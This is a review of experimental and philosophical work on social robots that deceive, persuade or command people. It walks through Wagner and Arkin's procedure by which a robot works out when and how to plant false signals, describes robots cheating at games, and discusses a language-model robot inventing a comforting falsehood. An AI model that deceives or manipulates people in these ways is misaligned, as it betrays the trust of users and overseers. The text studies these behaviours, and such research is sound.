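# Deception, Persuasion and Authority by Social Robots: The Experimental Evidence

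## What social robots are and how their influence on people is studied

Social robots are machines with a physical body, built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social signals. Some greet customers in shops or show visitors round museums. Many others are used only in university laboratories, where researchers in human-robot interaction study how much a robot can influence the person in front of it. Since about 2010, these researchers have had robots cheat at games, tell lies, give advice, side with a group against a lone participant and order people to continue tasks they wanted to stop.

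### What makes a robot social

*A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) defines these robots by a list of "human social" characteristics. A socially interactive robot expresses or perceives emotions, holds a conversation, forms models of the people around it, maintains relationships with them, uses natural cues such as gaze and gesture, and has a distinctive personality. It may also learn new social skills. An arm that welds car doors is not social in this sense, although it has a body and may work close to people. The survey includes influence among the uses of social robots, under the label "robot as persuasive machine", which covers robots used to change what people do, feel or think.

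Few robots have all of these traits, and often the appearance of a trait is enough. Fong and colleagues reproduce four classes of social robot from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, ordered roughly from shallow to deep. Robots in the first class merely evoke social feelings, because people tend to see human qualities in things they look after. Those in the second, called social interfaces, use humanlike cues, but their social behaviour is superficial and involves little modelling of the other person. Robots in the third class learn from people, for example by imitation, and those in the fourth seek people out to satisfy internal drives. Most of the robots in experiments on deception and obedience are social interfaces. Their lines come from a script or a hidden operator, and Fong and colleagues observed that recorded speech is enough for some applications. More recently, robots called generative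 social robots have begun to speak through large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which compose each reply during the conversation.

The experiments often use the same few robots. Nao, a small humanoid from Aldebaran Robotics, is 58 cm tall and weighs about 5.6 kg. The University of Waterloo's *NAO* lists 25 degrees of freedom (separate joint movements), microphones, two cameras and synthetic speech. It can walk, sit down, stand up and recognise voices and faces, according to the University of Sheffield's *Nao*. Pepper, from the same company under its later name, Softbank Robotics, is 120 cm tall, weighs 28 kg and has a touch screen on its chest, according to Generation Robots' *Technical specifications*. It rolls at up to 3 km/h, and the University of Sheffield's *Pepper* reports that it can identify emotions such as joy and anger.

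The other three look less like people. PR2, a research robot from Willow Garage, is 164 cm tall and weighs about 227 kg, according to Wevolver's *PR2*. It has two arms with grippers, a wheeled base that moves in any direction and cameras in its head and forearms (Technical University of Munich, *PR2@ICS*). Baxter is a two-armed factory robot with an animated face on a screen. It stood about six feet (1.8 m) tall when Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) used it as a coach in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*. The same researchers also modified a Roomba vacuum cleaner, adding a 3D-printed shell over its controls and a webcam on its back. On a database scale of human-likeness from 0 to 100, Nao scores about 46, Baxter 27 and the modified Roomba, by the researchers' estimate, 0.37. The Roomba still counts as a social robot because it spoke to participants in the same synthetic voice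 as Nao and turned its camera towards the screen they were working on.

Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, points out that the companies that tried to sell social robots, including the makers of Baxter and Pepper, failed to establish a market. Pepper's production paused in 2021 for lack of demand, according to the Science Museum Group's *'Pepper' humanoid robot by Softbank Robotics Europe*. Participants in experiments with these robots have therefore probably had little previous contact with one.

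### Persuasion, compliance, obedience and conformity

Suppose a woman is crossing an office lobby to take the lift to the third floor, and a robot is standing beside the lift doors.

Persuasion is a change in what someone thinks or chooses in response to a message that they are free to refuse. For example, a robot has persuaded someone if it remarks that climbing stairs is good for the heart and they change their mind as a result.

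Compliance means doing what one is asked to do, for whatever reason. If a robot asks someone to take the stairs and she does, she has complied, whether she thought it was a good idea, wanted to be polite, or suspected that the lift was broken. Haring and colleagues use the word in this broad sense, which they take from social psychology.

Obedience is a narrower term for compliance with an order that results from the supposed authority of whoever gives it. For example, a robot guarding a building orders a woman to use the stairs, and she does so because she believes it has authority over who rides in the lift.

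People conform when they shift their answer toward that of a group, which they may do without being asked to. Suppose someone asks everybody in a lobby which way up is quicker. Three robots answer "the stairs", and a woman who would otherwise have said "the lift" says "the stairs" too.

The last two terms draw on classic research on people: Solomon Asch's work on group pressure, from 1951, and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, from 1963 onwards. Robot researchers have borrowed from both, but using these terms can overstate what their data show. An onlooker sees the same thing, a woman on the stairs, whether the robot persuaded, asked or ordered her to go. A researcher needs some evidence of why she went before calling her behaviour obedience. Haring and colleagues gave their robots what they call delegated authority, meaning authority lent by the experimenter, but conceded that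 participants might not have recognised or accepted it. They reported their results as compliance, a safer term because it doesn't imply that participants accepted the robot's authority.

### Why people might respond socially to a machine

People who talk to a robot generally know that it is a machine. The best-known account of why they might still respond to it socially predates social robots and comes from research on desktop computers and television. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that "media equal real life": people's dealings with computers are fundamentally social, and "thinking will not make it go away". This account is called "computers are social actors", or CASA.

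The CASA theory rests on an evolutionary argument. As Heyselaar (2023) describes it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, only living creatures behaved socially for nearly all of human history, and the richest social behaviour came from other humans, so brains evolved fast, automatic reactions to social cues. A computer that praises someone for a job well done gives a similar cue and triggers the same reaction, even if the person doesn't believe the computer has feelings. This differs from anthropomorphism, which Reeves and Nass define as a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities, and which takes effort to maintain.

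To test the idea, Nass and colleagues took known findings about how people treat one another and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Their 1994 politeness study is the model case. People who rate an interviewer to her face tend to be kinder than people who give their ratings to a third party. In their version, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students entered their ratings of it on the same computer and others on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the same computer averaged 5.6 on an index of positive ratings and the others averaged 4.5, with ten students in each group.

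Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups scored 5.7. The sample was big enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original one, so chance is a poor explanation for the failure to replicate it. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to "emergent" technology, and that desktop computers are no longer new. This is still a conjecture, because the experiment included no new technology for comparison. Heyselaar also mentions that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so be polite on both. The scores are compatible with this, since both new groups scored about as high as the polite group had in 1994.

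Later work gives some support to the novelty explanation. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while those aged 43 to 51 still do, and attributes the difference to familiarity. But people in their forties have used computers for decades, so "familiarity" would have to mean growing up with machines that give social cues, rather than total hours of use.

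It is unclear whether the account holds for robots. *One size fits all?* (2026) took a task that measures considerate behaviour between people and used it with robots. Participants treated the robots less considerately than people treat other people, even after the researchers had adapted the task. The paper warns against assuming that findings about humans carry over to robots, and adds that robots in care homes and households may no longer count as emergent, although Thill's history of failed products suggests that for most people they still do. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the account to hold for chatbots and language models because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If so, it should also hold for generative social robots, but this is only an expectation.

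A rival explanation is that people who are polite to a computer have its programmer in mind, and that people who do as a robot says are obliging the researchers who put it there. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the version about programmers. All participants went through an identical session at a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the people who wrote the software. If everyone thinks of the programmer anyway, the two groups should respond alike. Their responses differed significantly, both in this version and in a second one that replaced the programmer with an imagined person on the network. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself.

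That settles less for robots than for computers, because in a laboratory an experimenter introduces the robot and usually stays nearby. Haring and colleagues call the experimenter the "true" authority figure in their own study. Participants pick up cues about what the researcher wants, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and may act on them whatever the robot does. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, included a remote-controlled robot as a comparison and found no sign that a robot's apparent autonomy affected obedience. They suspect that its perceived authority matters more. But apparent autonomy might also make no difference if participants were obeying the researcher, so the result doesn't show whose authority they were responding to.

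### Kinds of study and what they measure

In studies that use games, researchers count the players' moves. A common choice is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *One size fits all?* reviews earlier work that found people cooperated more with humans than with robots in this game. Games are particularly useful for studying cheating because the rules define in advance what counts as cheating.

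In a scripted laboratory task, the robot gives every participant the same lines in the same order. Haring and colleagues had people practise searching blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, with a coach at their side, until they felt ready for a test. Whenever a participant pressed the button to move on, the coach urged more practice with a scripted sentence, called a prod, up to four times and in firmer words each time. The researchers measured behaviour by how many more seconds people practised after first asking to stop, how many images they looked at and how accurately they worked.

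Some studies stage encounters with robots in everyday settings instead of a laboratory. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory, had it ask passers-by to let it in, and counted how many did. Agrawal and Williams (2018), in *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, ran a field experiment in which a PR2 robot gave people instructions, and examined how their obedience related to how aggressive and authoritative the robot seemed. Such studies are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but researchers have less control over who takes part and whether they come alone or in a group.

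In scenario studies, participants read about a robot or watch a video of one, then judge its conduct or say what they would do in that situation. Researchers can reach hundreds of people this way and can describe acts that would be hard to stage, such as a robot lying to a patient. The method measures only opinions and stated intentions, not how participants actually behave.

Many studies that observe behaviour also use questionnaires to ask people how much they liked or trusted the robot, and these ratings can differ from how people behaved. Several of Haring's participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them, but most of those with a robot coach had kept practising when it told them to.

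A meta-analysis, or pooled analysis, combines the results of earlier studies rather than collecting new data. The results must first be put on a common scale, usually an effect size such as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *d* of 0.5 is a difference of half a standard deviation. Counting the same participants twice distorts the combined result. Haring and colleagues had already published part of their data in 2019, so they ask anyone pooling the results to leave out the earlier report.

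### Hidden operators, control groups and debriefing

For most of this period, most robots could not hold a free conversation, so researchers often ran Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. This person, called the wizard, may choose the robot's replies from a list, steer it, or decide when it should look up.

The Wizard of Oz method began as a tool for engineers. As Thill recounts, a person stood in for the hardest part of a system under development, which in the original work was language processing. The developers collected data from these sessions and gradually replaced the wizard with code, finishing only when no wizard remained. Robot researchers have mostly dropped the replacement step. Thill objects that a permanent wizard lets them act out any scenario they can imagine, whether or not anyone knows how to build the robot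 in it. One exception, in Thill's view, is a proposal by Tom Williams and colleagues to use language models as temporary stand-ins, called "Scarecrows", for functions that engineers will build later. A Wizard of Oz result is therefore evidence of how people treat a robot they believe to be capable, but not evidence that such a robot exists.

Some researchers narrow the task so that the robot can run without a hidden human operator. Haring's robots ran on a program that reacted to events on the screen, such as a participant submitting an image, and stayed silent if anyone asked a question outside the script.

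A robot's effect on people can be measured only by comparison. Haring and colleagues used a human coach as their control. Like the robot, she kept to a script and ignored unscripted questions, so that what the coaches said differed as little as possible. Their first experiment also varied embodiment, the form in which an agent is present. Half the participants had the coach beside them and half saw the coach on live video. Comparisons like these show whether a robot gets more or less compliance than a person, or than the same robot on a screen, but not how long people would have kept practising without a coach. Haring and colleagues suggest adding a condition without a coach in future work, though they note that the experimenter would probably still exert some pressure.

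In nearly all of these studies, researchers mislead the participants and explain the deception afterwards in a debriefing. Haring's participants had no test to practise for, and the scores on the screen were invented. The debriefing also lets researchers discard results from people who recognised the deception. Haring's experimenter asked participants what they thought the study was about, whether they knew of Milgram's experiments and whether they had suspected anything. Of the 74 people in the first experiment, the researchers excluded five who recognised Milgram's wording in the prods, two who had extreme scores and seven who ran out of time. That left 60, or ten for each combination of coach and embodiment. Participants were not told until the debriefing that the experimenter had been watching through a webcam, and they apparently had not guessed, since some of them answered the robot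 back in strong language.

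## Whether a robot can deceive

Haring and colleagues' robot coaches urged people to practise for a test that did not exist. It seems natural to say that the researchers deceived the participants and used a robot to do it. Scholars disagree about whether this description fits every robot, partly because they disagree about what deception is and partly because they disagree about who is responsible for it, questions that are best treated separately.

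### Intention or effect

*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) notes that philosophers usually define deception partly by what the deceiver believes and intends. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) defines it in this way, as a deliberate act to make someone believe something known to be untrue. The best argument for requiring an intention is that it separates deceit from error. A stranger who sends a tourist the wrong way by mistake has not deceived anyone, even though the tourist gets just as lost. Likewise, a robot that announces rain on a dry day because of a faulty sensor has made an error. If robots have no intentions, what they say can be deceit only if a person behind the robot meant to mislead.

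Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) seem to reach the same conclusion in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of research on human-robot interaction. They write that a robot "cannot technically deceive" but can be an instrument of deception, and that only the humans who develop it are responsible for the consequences. They take this view from Sætra (2021), who compares robots to advanced costumes that a designer wears at a masquerade in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*.

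Sætra counts any action that misleads someone as deception, intended or not, and Esposito and colleagues agree that robots often deceive people unintentionally. Their argument is about responsibility and does not depend on defining deception by intention. Sætra holds that a robot doesn't own its actions, so a person must always answer for them, whether that is the producer, the distributor or the owner who put the robot to use.

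One argument for leaving intention out of the definition of deception comes from animals. In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin borrow a definition from Bond and Robinson's work on evolution, in which deception is "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". This covers a grasshopper whose colouring makes predators see only moss and rock, even though the grasshopper did not plan its colours. Danaher adds that a definition requiring intentions is awkward to apply to robots, because a robot may mislead people about whether it has intentions.

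In Danaher's account, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end. The end may belong to the robot or to someone else, such as the manufacturer. It need not be a conscious wish, since even a simple algorithm is set up to produce a particular output.

Requiring deception to serve an end excludes the mistaken stranger. A false weather report from a broken sensor serves no purpose, so it is an error under Danaher's definition. It doesn't meet Bond and Robinson's definition either, because it benefits nobody. Sætra's definition considers only the effect, so it would class the report as deception. A definition by function therefore keeps the main advantage of the intention view, which is that it separates deception from error, without requiring anyone to show that the robot has a mind.

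### A robot that works out when to mislead

Wagner and Arkin designed a procedure by which a robot decides whether and how to mislead someone. In their running example, attackers are about to overrun a military base, and a valuable robot there must hide in one of several corridors. An enemy soldier, the seeker, will search only one corridor.

The robot represents the situation as a payoff table, which lists what each combination of choices is worth to each side. In the simplest version there are two corridors, and the robot has decided to hide in the left one. If the seeker finds the robot, the seeker gains 10 points and the robot loses 10; otherwise the robot gains 10 and the seeker loses 10.

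| Seeker searches | Robot's payoff | Seeker's true payoff | Payoff the robot wants the seeker to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | +10 | +10 − 20 = −10 |
| Right | +10 | −10 | −10 + 20 = +10 |

Before it tries to mislead anyone, the robot checks the table for dependence and conflict. Dependence is how much the robot's payoff varies with what the seeker does. If the seeker's choice makes no difference to the robot, it gains nothing from a false signal. Conflict means that what is good for one side is bad for the other. If their interests coincide, the robot does better with a true signal.

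Wagner and Arkin score each situation on dependence and on agreement between the two sides' interests, which ranges from −1 (fully competitive) to 1 (fully cooperative). In their worked examples, a situation warrants deception if dependence is above 0.49 and agreement is below −0.33. A purely competitive game meets both conditions, with scores of 0.5 and −1, as does the prisoner's dilemma, with 0.8 and −0.8. Lending money to a friend, an example of what they call a trust situation, scores 1.0 for dependence but does not warrant deception because its agreement score of 0.2 is above the threshold.

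If the situation passes, the robot works out what to make the seeker believe. It finds the seeker's action that would be worst for the robot, here searching the left corridor, then lowers the seeker's payoff for that action by 20 points and raises the payoff for the alternative by 20. A seeker who believed these numbers, shown in the last column of the table, would go right.

The robot still has to create that belief. It has a set of false signals, such as heat, noise or muddy tracks in a particular corridor, and a model of how the seeker would infer the robot's location from them. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. In an example with three corridors, if all three clues are in the right-hand corridor, the modelled seeker assigns a 93% chance to the robot being there and about 3.5% to each of the other corridors. The robot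 multiplies the payoffs by these probabilities to predict how the table will look to the seeker. It does this for every signal and picks the one whose predicted table is closest to its target table. Then it gives that signal and hides in the left-hand corridor.

Wagner and Arkin tested the check on 1,000 random payoff tables. Only 19.1% warranted deception, but simulated robots that misled their opponents in those cases did significantly better overall than robots that never did. They also simulated a game of hide-and-seek with three corridors, varying how much the hider knew about the seeker's sensors. Seekers had different combinations of vision, hearing and infrared sensors, and false tracks can't mislead a seeker that can't see them. The hider escaped 78% of the time when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors and 95% when it knew about all of them, compared with about 67% expected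 if the seeker searched at random.

They also ran 20 trials with small wheeled robots. The hider knocked over coloured markers on the way to one hiding place, then turned off to another. It escaped 15 times, which is weak evidence by itself, because a random search would have missed it about 13 times. It is more persuasive that the hider escaped in all 13 trials in which it knocked over the markers it meant to. All five failures came after it hit the wrong marker or missed.

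This robot comes close to having an intention to mislead. It represents what the seeker believes, which belief in the seeker would benefit the robot, and which act would produce that belief. Someone who thinks that only people deceive can reply that Wagner and Arkin supplied the payoffs, the thresholds and the stock of signals, and that the robot understands none of them. But this reply implies that intending to deceive requires more than planning to cause a false belief, and defenders of the intention view have to explain what else it requires. The experiments can't settle this. They also don't show whether the procedure would fool people, because the seekers were machines too.

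### Sentences that nobody wrote

A generative social robot presents the opposite difficulty, since it may say something false without any visible plan, its own or anyone else's. Suppose such a robot in a care home falsely tells a resident that her daughter phoned this morning. No programmer wrote the sentence, and nobody who built or installed the robot knew it would say this.

If deception requires an intention, and the language model has none, the robot's false statement is just an error, like a misprint in a newspaper. That is hard to accept if the robot regularly says such things because they keep residents cheerful. A defender of the intention view could answer that the makers wanted a robot that says pleasing things and knew that some of them would be false. But foreseeing false statements is different from intending them, so this answer replaces intention with foresight or carelessness.

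Sætra's account of responsibility fits this case better. It holds people responsible for a machine they designed to be unpredictable, even when they could not have known what it would do. The designers must therefore answer for the invented phone call, but the account leaves open whether inventing it was deception or a mistake.

Under a functional definition, whether the robot's false report of a phone call counts as deception depends on how it came about. Training shapes what a language model produces, much as natural selection shapes a grasshopper's colouring. If training rewarded replies that keep people talking, and reporting a phone call has that effect, the falsehood serves an end and counts as deception even though nobody composed it. If the model only filled a gap with something plausible, the falsehood is an error. The resident can't tell which it is, and the developers may not know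 either. Danaher recommends asking whose ends a robot's signals serve, and calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac question", after the play in which a man woos a woman with another man's letters.

Much simpler robots have already produced false signals that nobody programmed. Wagner and Arkin describe work by Floreano and colleagues, who let the signals of robot colonies evolve over generations. When the robots in a colony were genetically dissimilar and selection favoured individuals over whole colonies, some evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. Sætra would still hold the experimenters responsible, because they chose what selection would reward. The false signals count as deception if deception is defined by its function, but not if it requires intention.

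For most of the experiments on people, the dispute makes little practical difference. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of deceptive robots. They included a study only if the deception was deliberately programmed, so someone intended to mislead the participants in all 16.

### What a robot can deceive people about

Danaher sorts robot deception by what the false signal is about. In external state deception, the robot misrepresents the world outside itself. A medical robot would do this if it gave a patient false information about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot seems to have an ability or inner state that it lacks. Sætra's example is a robot that looks sad as it delivers bad news. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability or state it has, as when it turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed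 camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks ordinary moral rules suffice for external state deception, so a robot's lie is wrong if it would be wrong for a person to tell it. Danaher also argues that superficial state deception is mostly not deception. Nobody can inspect another person's feelings directly, so people judge whether a partner's love is real by how the partner behaves. Danaher argues that other kinds of evidence, such as having a brain, don't outweigh behaviour. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake. So if a robot behaves in every respect as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to treat the care as genuine. Danaher calls this position ethical behaviourism. It is a position on what evidence people should go by, not on whether the robot really feels anything.

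The behaviour has to be complete and consistent, however. Painted eyes are no reason to think a robot can see. Better evidence would be that its gaze follows people or that it can describe what they are wearing. Few of the robots in laboratory experiments would pass similar tests for emotion, because they have only a short script. Observers can also have evidence about a scripted robot that they lack about other people. Anyone who has seen a researcher type "I am sad" knows why the robot says it, and the explanation involves no sadness. Danaher's argument is stronger for a robot whose behaviour is rich and has no such simple explanation.

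Hidden state deception worries Danaher most, because it can amount to betrayal. Companies market some robots as companions, and a robot that shares someone's daily life may earn the kind of trust people give to friends and family. If it secretly works against its user's interests, it breaks that trust. Danaher acknowledges the irony that a robot can betray a friendship only if the friendship was real, so the argument needs the claim that a robot's outward signs of affection are not in themselves deceptive. Members of the public may see it differently, since AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports that people accepted a robot's lie that spared someone pain but not one about its own capabilities.

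Sætra objects that superficial and hidden state deception can't be separated in this way, because showing a false trait always conceals a true one. A robot that fakes empathy hides its lack of empathy, and one that strokes its chin before answering hides its ability to answer at once. Only the second example fits Danaher's definition of hidden state deception, which requires the robot to conceal something it has. A lack of empathy is not an ability or a state in that sense. The objection therefore shows that one gesture can belong to both types, but not that every gesture does. A robot that appears to look at someone but can't see, for example, conceals only its lack of sight. Esposito and colleagues nevertheless side with Sætra and merge the two types into a single category of deception about the robot's own states.

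According to Esposito and colleagues, Shim and Arkin (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, classify deception by whom the robot deceives (a human or something else), who benefits (the robot or another), and whether the robot deceives through its body or its behaviour. Two options on each dimension give eight types. The robot that hides from soldiers deceives for its own benefit. A rescue robot that calms a trapped person by falsely saying that help is minutes away deceives for that person's benefit. Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, use "other-oriented" only for benevolent cases like this one. The scheme does not classify deception by what the falsehood is about, so it complements Danaher's types.

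### Friendly design and users who know better

Sætra shifts attention from the deceiver to the person deceived, an approach that owes much to Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write on robot ethics. The Sharkeys argue that a friendly design can deceive even when its makers don't intend it to. One of their examples is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. Its manufacturers didn't want anyone to take it for a living seal, but its looks and movements can still give the impression that it has feelings. The Sharkeys compare Paro to the baby dolls that carers give to people with dementia. The dolls' makers designed them as toys for children, yet some patients believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it.

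The Sharkeys don't condemn all such illusions, and accept that robot pets can improve people's wellbeing. They consider a deception wrong if it does harm, whatever its makers intended. They fear that people who think a robot cares about them will neglect human company or confide in a machine that passes on what they say. They also fear that people who overestimate a robot's understanding will leave it in charge of children or patients. They admit that much of this is speculative, partly because testing it by leaving infants with robots would be unethical.

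An obvious objection to calling robots deceptive is that most users know they are machines. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic. People at a magic show enjoy the trick without believing that the magician has supernatural powers, and people can enjoy a robot in the same way. Damiano and Dumouchel, whose argument Danaher reports, go further and hold that a robot's emotional cues trigger immediate reactions that don't depend on beliefs, and so don't require false ones.

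Sætra's distinction between full and partial deception partly answers this. Full deception occurs when someone believes that a robot is a human being or an animal. Partial deception occurs when someone knows that it is a machine but can't help responding as if it were alive. Sætra compares this to a poster of a pair of eyes, which can make people behave better even though nobody thinks the poster is watching.

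Calling the response to such a poster "deception" stretches the word, since people also flinch at horror films that have not deceived them. The Sharkeys could better answer that knowing a robot is a machine rules out only one false belief. A woman may know that Paro runs on a battery and still think, wrongly, that it recognises her and misses her when she is out. The comparison with magic also works best for an audience that understands the trick, and small children and people with dementia often don't.

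Babel and colleagues try to grade designs by how far they invite such beliefs. A Level 0 system, such as an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, makes no claim to be humanlike. A Level 1 system has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a robot. A Level 2 system speaks as if it had aims of its own and doesn't correct that impression, like an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" A Level 3 system claims to be a self with emotions and a lasting identity. The levels depend on what the machine claims, so a few words can change a system's level. A vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, but drops to Level 1 if it adds that it is a robot and can't really love anything.

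Babel and colleagues recommend Level 1 for most uses. They would allow Level 2 only for a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and Level 3 only in rare cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives. They define deception as a deliberate act, but their framework also covers humanlike features that designers added without thinking about the effect. In practice they judge the design by what it suggests, which is close to the Sharkeys' position.

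The levels guide designers and don't measure what users believe. People name their vacuum cleaners even though the machines make no claims about themselves, and a robot that reminds users it is only a machine may not change how they feel about it. Babel and colleagues also mention research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it keeps denying that it has aims of its own. If that is right, some robots are useful partly because they seem to have such aims, an impression that Level 1 would have them correct.

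## Experiments with robots that cheat or feint in games

A robot can seem to have aims of its own without stating them, for instance by cheating to win a game. Perceived agency is researchers' term for how far people see a robot as acting on its own intentions.

### A robot that changed its hand

Most later experiments build on *No Fair!!* (2010), which Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati conducted at Yale University. Participants played rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot shaped like an infant. In the lecture slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, Hart describes three versions of the game, each lasting 20 rounds. In the control version, Nico played fairly. In the "verbal cheat" version, it declared itself the winner of three rounds that it had lost or tied. In the "action cheat" version, it changed its hand to the winning symbol in three such rounds and then declared itself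 the winner. For example, if a player's paper had beaten Nico's rock, Nico switched to scissors and announced that it had won.

According to Hart, the fair game bored people. Players blamed the false announcements on a malfunction, but thought the robot that changed its hand was cheating. They also became more engaged with that robot and credited it with more agency. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that Short's team took the number of words people spoke to the robot as a sign of perceived agency. The team also asked players to describe the robot's behaviour in their own words after the game. It concluded that cheating suggested a mental state, the desire to win.

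A false announcement could be an honest mistake, because robots often misread what is in front of them, and one that mistakes a player's paper for scissors will announce the wrong winner. A robot is much less likely to change its gesture by accident, since it has to see the player's move correctly, work out what beats it and then act after the time for choosing has passed. A suspicious player might have noticed that the false announcements always favoured Nico, but there were only three of them. If each mistake were equally likely to favour either side, all three would favour the robot one time in eight.

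Players who take a robot's cheating for a malfunction don't necessarily accept it as fair. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) report that players in both cheating versions rated the interaction as less fair and less honest than players in the control version did.

People do not always excuse a robot that reports a false result. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which the robot Robovie miscounted the items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable. The prize may have made students less willing to excuse a mistake, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish why Robovie got more blame than Nico.

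A member of the research team secretly operated Nico, so the changes to its hand did reflect an intention, but a person's. The experiment also did not rule out the simpler explanation that people saw agency in the action cheat's extra, conspicuous movement rather than in the cheating.

### Cheating to win and cheating to lose

Litoiu, Ullman, Kim and Scassellati (2015) addressed this problem in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*. Their robot also changed its hand at rock-paper-scissors, but not always to its own advantage. It cheated to win, to lose, to turn a win into a draw or to turn a loss into a draw. Yasuda and colleagues report that people saw more agency in the robot that cheated to win than in any of the others, both during the game and afterwards. Since the hand changed in every version, movement alone can't explain the difference. Advantage to the robot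 alone can't explain it either, because people saw less agency in the robot that turned a loss into a draw, even though it also took a win away from the player.

Litoiu's team thought humans might have a "cheating detector", an evolved ability to spot those who exploit them. Yasuda and colleagues point out that the results also fit a negativity bias, the tendency to blame bad outcomes on an outside agent while taking credit for good ones. Only the robot that cheated to win made players lose the round, which gave them a bad outcome to blame on it.

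Yasuda and colleagues tested another idea, that any breach of a social norm makes people look for a mind behind it. Putting an empty carton in a bin is normal behaviour, but someone who drops it in the street may seem lazy or indifferent to the environment. If this is why cheating makes a robot seem like an agent, rudeness should have the same effect.

Eighty people, 20 in each of four groups, played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao robot controlled by a hidden operator. The first ten rounds were normal. In the next ten, the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost. In the cheating group, it changed its gesture and claimed the win. In the cursing group it swore, and in the insulting group it told the player "you still suck at this game". In the control group, it said that it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it.

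Swearing, insults and cheating all provoked much more visible emotion than stretching did. People were more often amused when the robot swore at them or insulted them, and more often angry, confused or surprised when it cheated. They also talked more to the cheating robot. On average, players in that group spoke 35% of their words in the two rounds with a cheat, compared with 15% in the equivalent rounds for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. The difference between cheating and insults just missed statistical significance.

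After the game, two coders who did not know each player's group read the players' written descriptions of the robot. Players in the cheating group described it as an agent, and as having beliefs, intentions or desires, significantly more often than the control group did. One complained that it had "rigged the game in his own favor". The cursing and insulting groups did not differ significantly from the control group.

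The experiment doesn't establish that cheating makes a robot seem more like an agent than rudeness does. The cheating group differed significantly from the control group, but not from the cursing and insulting groups, and participants described the robot as an agent somewhat more often after curses and insults than after stretching. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of rudeness. Yasuda and colleagues also note that the robot used the same curse or insult both times, which may have made it sound mechanical, whereas the cheat varied with the player's move.

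Negativity bias also remains a possible explanation, because the cheat took a win away from the player and the insults and curses did not. A useful comparison would be a robot that made players lose a round through an obvious accident. If people saw little agency in that robot, the bad outcome alone could not explain the effect. The reason for the effect is unsettled, but the evidence that cheating raises perceived agency is fairly good. Several experiments have found it, though most come from the same group at Yale and use the same game.

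### A person and a robot cheating at Battleship

The experiments above did not compare the robot with a human cheat, but Ullman and colleagues did, using videos of Battleship, a game in which players hide ships on a grid and take turns to call out shots. They recruited 200 people online and kept 179 after checking whether they had understood the rules and watched properly. Each person saw two games won by a player called Kevin, who was a man for some viewers and a Nao for others. Kevin played honestly in one video, and in the other he moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Viewers then rated him on scales from 1 to 7.

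| Average rating | Man, honest | Man, cheating | Nao, honest | Nao, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating badly damaged trust in both players, to a similar degree. It also made the man seem slightly less intelligent and the robot slightly more intelligent, a statistically significant difference. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared each player with others of its kind, so moving a ship seemed a crude trick for a man but a surprisingly clever one for a robot. If so, the difference in perceived intelligence should fade as people get used to robots.

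Cheating also raised the ratings for intentionality, by 0.79 points for the man and 0.38 for the robot. This difference suggests that viewers more readily saw the man's cheating as deliberate, but it was not quite significant, and Ullman and colleagues admit that the question may have confused people. The viewers also had no stake in the game and may have judged it more calmly than a player would. Esposito and colleagues excluded from their review studies in which people only watched a robot deceive others, because they wanted to know how deception affects its targets.

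### Deception that players missed or excused

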